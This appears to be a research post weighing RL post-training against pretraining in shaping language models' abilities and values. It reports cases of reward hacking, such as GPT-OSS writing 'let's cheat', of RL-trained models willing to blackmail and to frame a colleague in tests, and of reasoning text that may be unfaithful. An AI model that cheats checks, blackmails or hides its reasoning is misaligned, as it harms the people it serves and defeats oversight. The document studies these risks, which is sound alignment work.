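Sampling takes most of an RL run's GPU-time, but usually not most of its operations. Combining parity in FLOP from one source with a 90% sampling share from a timing study therefore mixes operations with GPU-time.

Sampling contributes to what the model learns, because the model trains on the sampled tokens, and the scores of discarded rollouts can decide which others it trains on. But there is a sensible reason to leave the compute for sampling out of an RL total. A pretraining total doesn't include the effort of writing the web, so without sampling, both totals measure the compute used to turn existing text into weight changes.

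### How much is the discount worth?

Suppose RL used exactly as many FLOP as pretraining. If the trainer used every sampled token once, removing the sampling leaves 75% of the RL total. If it discarded four-fifths of the tokens, about 38% is left. The table applies the share formula from earlier to these and other cases, ignoring reward evaluation:

| RL equals pretraining in | Sampling | RL total left without sampling | Ratio falls by a factor of |
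|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | Trainer uses every token | 75% | 1.3 |
| FLOP | Trainer discards 60% of tokens | 55% | 1.8 |
| FLOP | Trainer discards 80% of tokens | 38% | 2.7 |
| GPU-time | 75% of the time | 25% | 4 |
| GPU-time | 95% of the time | 5% | 20 |

The discount is larger in GPU-time because it also removes the hours in which the sampling chips were mostly idle. The published time shares support a factor of about 20 at most. A trainer would have to use only about one sampled token in 3,000 to lower a ratio in FLOP by a factor of 1,000.

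Even the smallest remainder in the table is a lot of training. InstructGPT's RL, including sampling, probably took at most 0.3% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, and it helped turn a text predictor into an assistant. Growth in RL compute could also cancel the discount quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI cited a tenfold increase in post-training compute every four months. At that rate, RL would make up for a 2.7-fold discount in less than two months.

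The argument also assumes that a model changes in proportion to the compute left after discounting rollouts. This is false even within RL, since runs with equal total compute have produced models with different abilities. The conclusion that RL changes a model little may still be right for the open models researchers have measured, because RL generally changed their weights and outputs less than SFT did. But the evidence for this comes from those measurements, not from the compute argument. Fresh sampling was probably one reason the change was small, so treating rollouts as irrelevant leaves out part of the explanation.

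### Where the orders of magnitude come from

Some analysts estimate that RL contributes thousands of times less than its compute suggests. They compare the information in each pretraining token with the single bit that a pass-or-fail reward provides for a whole rollout. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a pretraining token provides up to 16 bits early in training, and about 3 once the model can predict most of it from context. A pass-or-fail reward on a million-token agent task provides at most a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, the Initiative estimates that RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

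This barely depends on whether sampling counts as training, because a run yields the same number of rewards either way. Excluding sampling even makes RL look slightly more efficient, since its compute falls from 8N to 6N FLOP per token, which raises its bits per operation by a third.

The Initiative cautions that its figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from either kind of training. It adds that rewards for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that some of the information in web text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

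A commenter on the forum LessWrong used the same kind of count to estimate how much of training RL would have to make up to shape a model as much as pretraining does. In pretraining, every forward pass produces something the training program can score, while RL needs around 1,000 passes for one score. On this count, the threshold is 99.9% of training, rather than just over half. The commenter expected this to be an overestimate. One reply argued that the gap was even larger, because pretraining scores every token in a passage. Another objected that the policy gradient reaches every token in a rollout, however the reward arrived. That gradient carries less Shannon information, a measure that ignores how hard the information is to use, but the gap may be smaller in "V-information", which counts only what a learner with limited computing power can extract. The threshold also depends heavily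 on rollout length. With 10,000 tokens per rollout it rises to 99.99%, even if the model's values are the same.

### Byrnes's case for imitation

In his July 2026 post, Byrnes argues that models get most of their capabilities from imitation (pretraining and supervised fine-tuning). His argument doesn't rely on the rollout discount, and he had already taken this view in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He calls RL an elephant in the room and imitation Mount Everest. One commenter agreed that imitation contributes more but thought the gap was by now much less extreme.

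His figure of 0.01% for RLVR's share of the information is plausible as a count of bits. On the Initiative's numbers, RL's share would be about 0.0025%, assuming equal compute and rollouts of 10,000 tokens. But a small share of the information doesn't imply an equally small share of the weight changes, because optimisers such as AdamW largely rescale the gradient.

The commenter who challenged this inference also gave rival estimates from Anthropic's model Fable. In these estimates, a pretraining token moves the weights about three times as far as an RL token, and a whole rollout moves them 300 times as far as a pretraining token. With equal numbers of pretraining and RL tokens, RL would account for about a quarter of the movement. These are a chatbot's guesses, which the commenter says are very uncertain, and adding up movements ignores steps that cancel out. But the implied share is thousands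 of times higher than 0.01%, and Byrnes offers no competing measurement. He wrote that it would be interesting to compare the distance from a random network to a base model with the distance from there to the model after RLVR, but that he couldn't immediately find such a comparison. A reply relayed a researcher's summary that post-training changes little and leaves the KL divergence low on pretraining data, but that is also the text on which one would expect RL to change the model's predictions least.

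Another reader asked why companies would put a fifth of their compute into such an inefficient method. In response, Byrnes changed a heading from the claim that a GPU-hour of RL should contribute orders of magnitude less to capabilities than a GPU-hour of imitation to the claim that it conveys orders of magnitude less information. This is a real concession, since the compute argument was about contribution. He explained that RLVR makes a small change that companies badly want, and that imitation can produce this change only by copying a model that already has it. Someone else added that a compute budget reflects what each method adds at the margin, not what it contributed in total. On that commenter's figures, ten times more pretraining removes only about 11% of the loss that training could still remove, so RL can be the better use of additional compute even if pretraining contributed most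 of the model's capabilities.

Byrnes also offers evidence that doesn't depend on counting bits. AI companies still pay for human data to imitate. Models without RLVR can approach the performance of models with it if they get many attempts, a better sampling algorithm, or a majority vote among copies with randomly perturbed weights. An interpretability paper he cites concludes that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves it already has, such as backtracking or trying another strategy. He warns against relying on these papers because they studied open models that are now old.

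He is also sceptical of ProRL's claim that long RL can create new abilities. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If RL raises each step to 95%, the model solves it 36% of the time, yet it has only become more reliable at steps it could already take. This is a good reason not to read too much into a base model's total failure. By Byrnes's own measure of selection, however, RL supplied about 65 bits here, compared with 10 in his invented example. (He would answer that imitation supplies far more bits on long problems too.)

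*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for both views. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it performed after RL, but on hard chess puzzles RL brought out moves that had been nearly absent before.

### Is readable reasoning a sign of light RL?

Byrnes also points to the chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so nothing in RL forces the chain of thought to stay readable. He argues that if RL had remade the model, its chain of thought should have drifted towards what looks like random tokens. Because it is still mostly recognisable language, though odd in places, he concludes that imitation must still dominate. Rohin Shah, in a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, started from the premise that imitation dominates and predicted that the chain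 of thought will stay readable for some time. Using these two inferences to support each other would be circular.

One objection is that readable text can hide a change in how the model controls its reasoning. A commenter pointed out that a transcript can be intelligible and still be compressed, incomplete, or unrelated to what caused the answer. Models do much of their computation between tokens and use written language to keep track of a long argument. RL could change which ideas a model pursues, and when it gives up on them, without changing its vocabulary. Similarly, mathematicians sometimes reach an insight by a route they can't describe and then write it up in ordinary terms.

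Byrnes accepted that RL can add some new ways of thinking behind readable text, but denied that it could have transformed the model completely. He gave the example of a teenager in her first number theory class who becomes a research mathematician. Her later notes would baffle her younger self, even the parts in words, and he argued that RLVR has done nothing like that to a language model's reasoning. That seems right, but it rules out only an extreme amount of influence, because a model can acquire a new goal without such a large change in how it reasons.

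A second problem is that developers may have trained models to write readable reasoning. Commenters under *The unintelligibility is ours* disagreed about this. One reported that Anthropic had directly supervised its models' reasoning text until recently, and that it used reasoning from those models in the initial training of later ones. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on readable examples after finding R1-Zero's reasoning hard to follow. If developers do this routinely, readable reasoning is weak evidence of what RL does without such training.

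OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of drift. It produced strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and on science questions it used the word "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as web text does. A commenter who had worked on a study of o3 attributed the worst repetition to safety training after the main RL. Before that training, the text had drifted in meaning but repeated itself much less. Another participant noted that models from several companies wrote far more normally, though they probably had much more RL than o3.

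Readability therefore doesn't track the amount of RL. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read after a comparatively small RL run, and some models with much heavier RL are easy to follow. Readability is an even weaker guide to values, because a model can express bad intentions in clear English. Yudelson and Ivanov reported, for example, that GPT-OSS wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

### Would a small change leave values intact?

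Even if RL changes a model only slightly, its values may not survive. After 24 updates, Jose and Stastny's models were willing to blackmail and to frame a colleague in tests unrelated to their coding tasks. Those runs used a tiny fraction of the compute that remains after any of the discounts above.

The word "humanlike" is also too broad. Byrnes's example is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft released in Bing in 2023, which he believes was trained by imitation alone. It was badly misaligned, but in a very human way. People hope that the decent part of the human range will survive RL, and some of that came from post-training. Developers chose the example answers and the preferences that made assistants polite and helpful. So the question is partly whether the effects of one kind of post-training survive another, and a comparison with pretraining compute can't test that.

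Byrnes expects capabilities built by RL to come with ruthless pursuit of whatever the reward measures, while imitation keeps a model within the human range. He thinks current models fit this pattern because they get some of their capabilities from RLVR and are ruthless some of the time. On this view, more RLVR makes models less nice. Measures such as inoculation prompting can reduce the damage, but he doesn't expect them to reverse the trend, and he says it is unclear how quickly models will change.

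In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes takes the idea to its limit by imagining language models shut in a box for what would feel to them like centuries, developing new ideas and updating their weights with the ones worth keeping. He argues that whatever selects those ideas has to judge them by their consequences, or errors would pile up. Over time, everything in the models would come from that selection, and the influence of pretraining would fade away. No current RL run is like this, but the thought experiment shows why learning a lot from human text doesn't by itself guarantee that humanlike values survive, if training keeps replacing what was learned.

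He then concludes that if RLVR is still a comparatively small part of what makes a model work, and it already causes obvious misalignment, that is a bad sign for models that will get much more of it. The more heavily someone discounts RL's compute, the more misbehaviour each remaining unit of compute must have produced, so anyone who cites RL's low share as good news also has to account for that misbehaviour.

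His warning assumes that more RL brings more of the same trouble. Hacker-Opus is some reason to doubt that, because it had much heavier RL than Jose and Stastny's models but seemed to misbehave less broadly, though the tasks and tests also differed.

According to a footnote in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge's argument that RL's few bits are well aimed assumes a perfectly specified reward. If the model can earn reward by cheating the check, the same bits train it to cheat.

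### A better case for optimism

A stronger case for the survival of humanlike values doesn't depend on compute. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the idea that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from those a model learned in pretraining. On this view, even intensive RL could produce something humanlike, because it works on a character made from human material. Developers could also improve the outcome before RL begins, for example by adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data.

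RL's sampling may also help humanlike values survive. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which a behaviour that a model explores early can get locked in over others that earn a similar reward. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 20% of the time, cheats successfully 5% of the time and otherwise fails, and the checker rewards both kinds of success equally. In a simple model with one adjustable score per behaviour, the average update raises each score in proportion to the behaviour's probability times its advantage, so the honest score rises four times as fast as the cheating one. Chance widens the lead, because 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain no cheating. RL would therefore tend to strengthen the good habits a model starts with.

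RL's narrowness is a third reason to hope that humanlike values survive it. The Initiative suspects that the shortage of information makes RL's effects narrow. DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at the game they trained on, but training on one Atari game usually interfered with learning another. Millidge similarly argues that RL can move a language model only a short distance, in a very precise direction. If RL works this way on language models, it could make a model excellent at coding while barely changing how it treats a grieving user.

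Each of these has a known weak point. The rich-get-richer effect protects honesty only while honesty gets as much reward as cheating, which wasn't the case in Jose and Stastny's coding tasks, where correct solutions failed the tests. Their models' misconduct also spread far beyond coding, so training on a narrow task can have broad effects. And if rewarding a model for cheating selects a character who cheats, that character is still humanlike, but nobody wanted it.

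The persona account is also least certain for models trained with the most RL. In *Persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure whether post-training also gives models goals beyond producing plausible text or a kind of agency that doesn't belong to any character, and whether the account will hold for future systems. The LessWrong version, *The persona selection model*, lists the effect of scaling up RL as an open question. A commenter there compared this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which RL begins to have a significant effect as its compute overtakes pretraining's.

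That comparison again uses the compute ratio to measure RL's influence, and nobody has shown that anything special happens when the ratio reaches one. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* asks where RL stops amplifying human characters and starts producing something more alien, and how anyone could measure the transition. The only person who replied pointed to some earlier posts and doubted that anyone knew the answer in much more detail.
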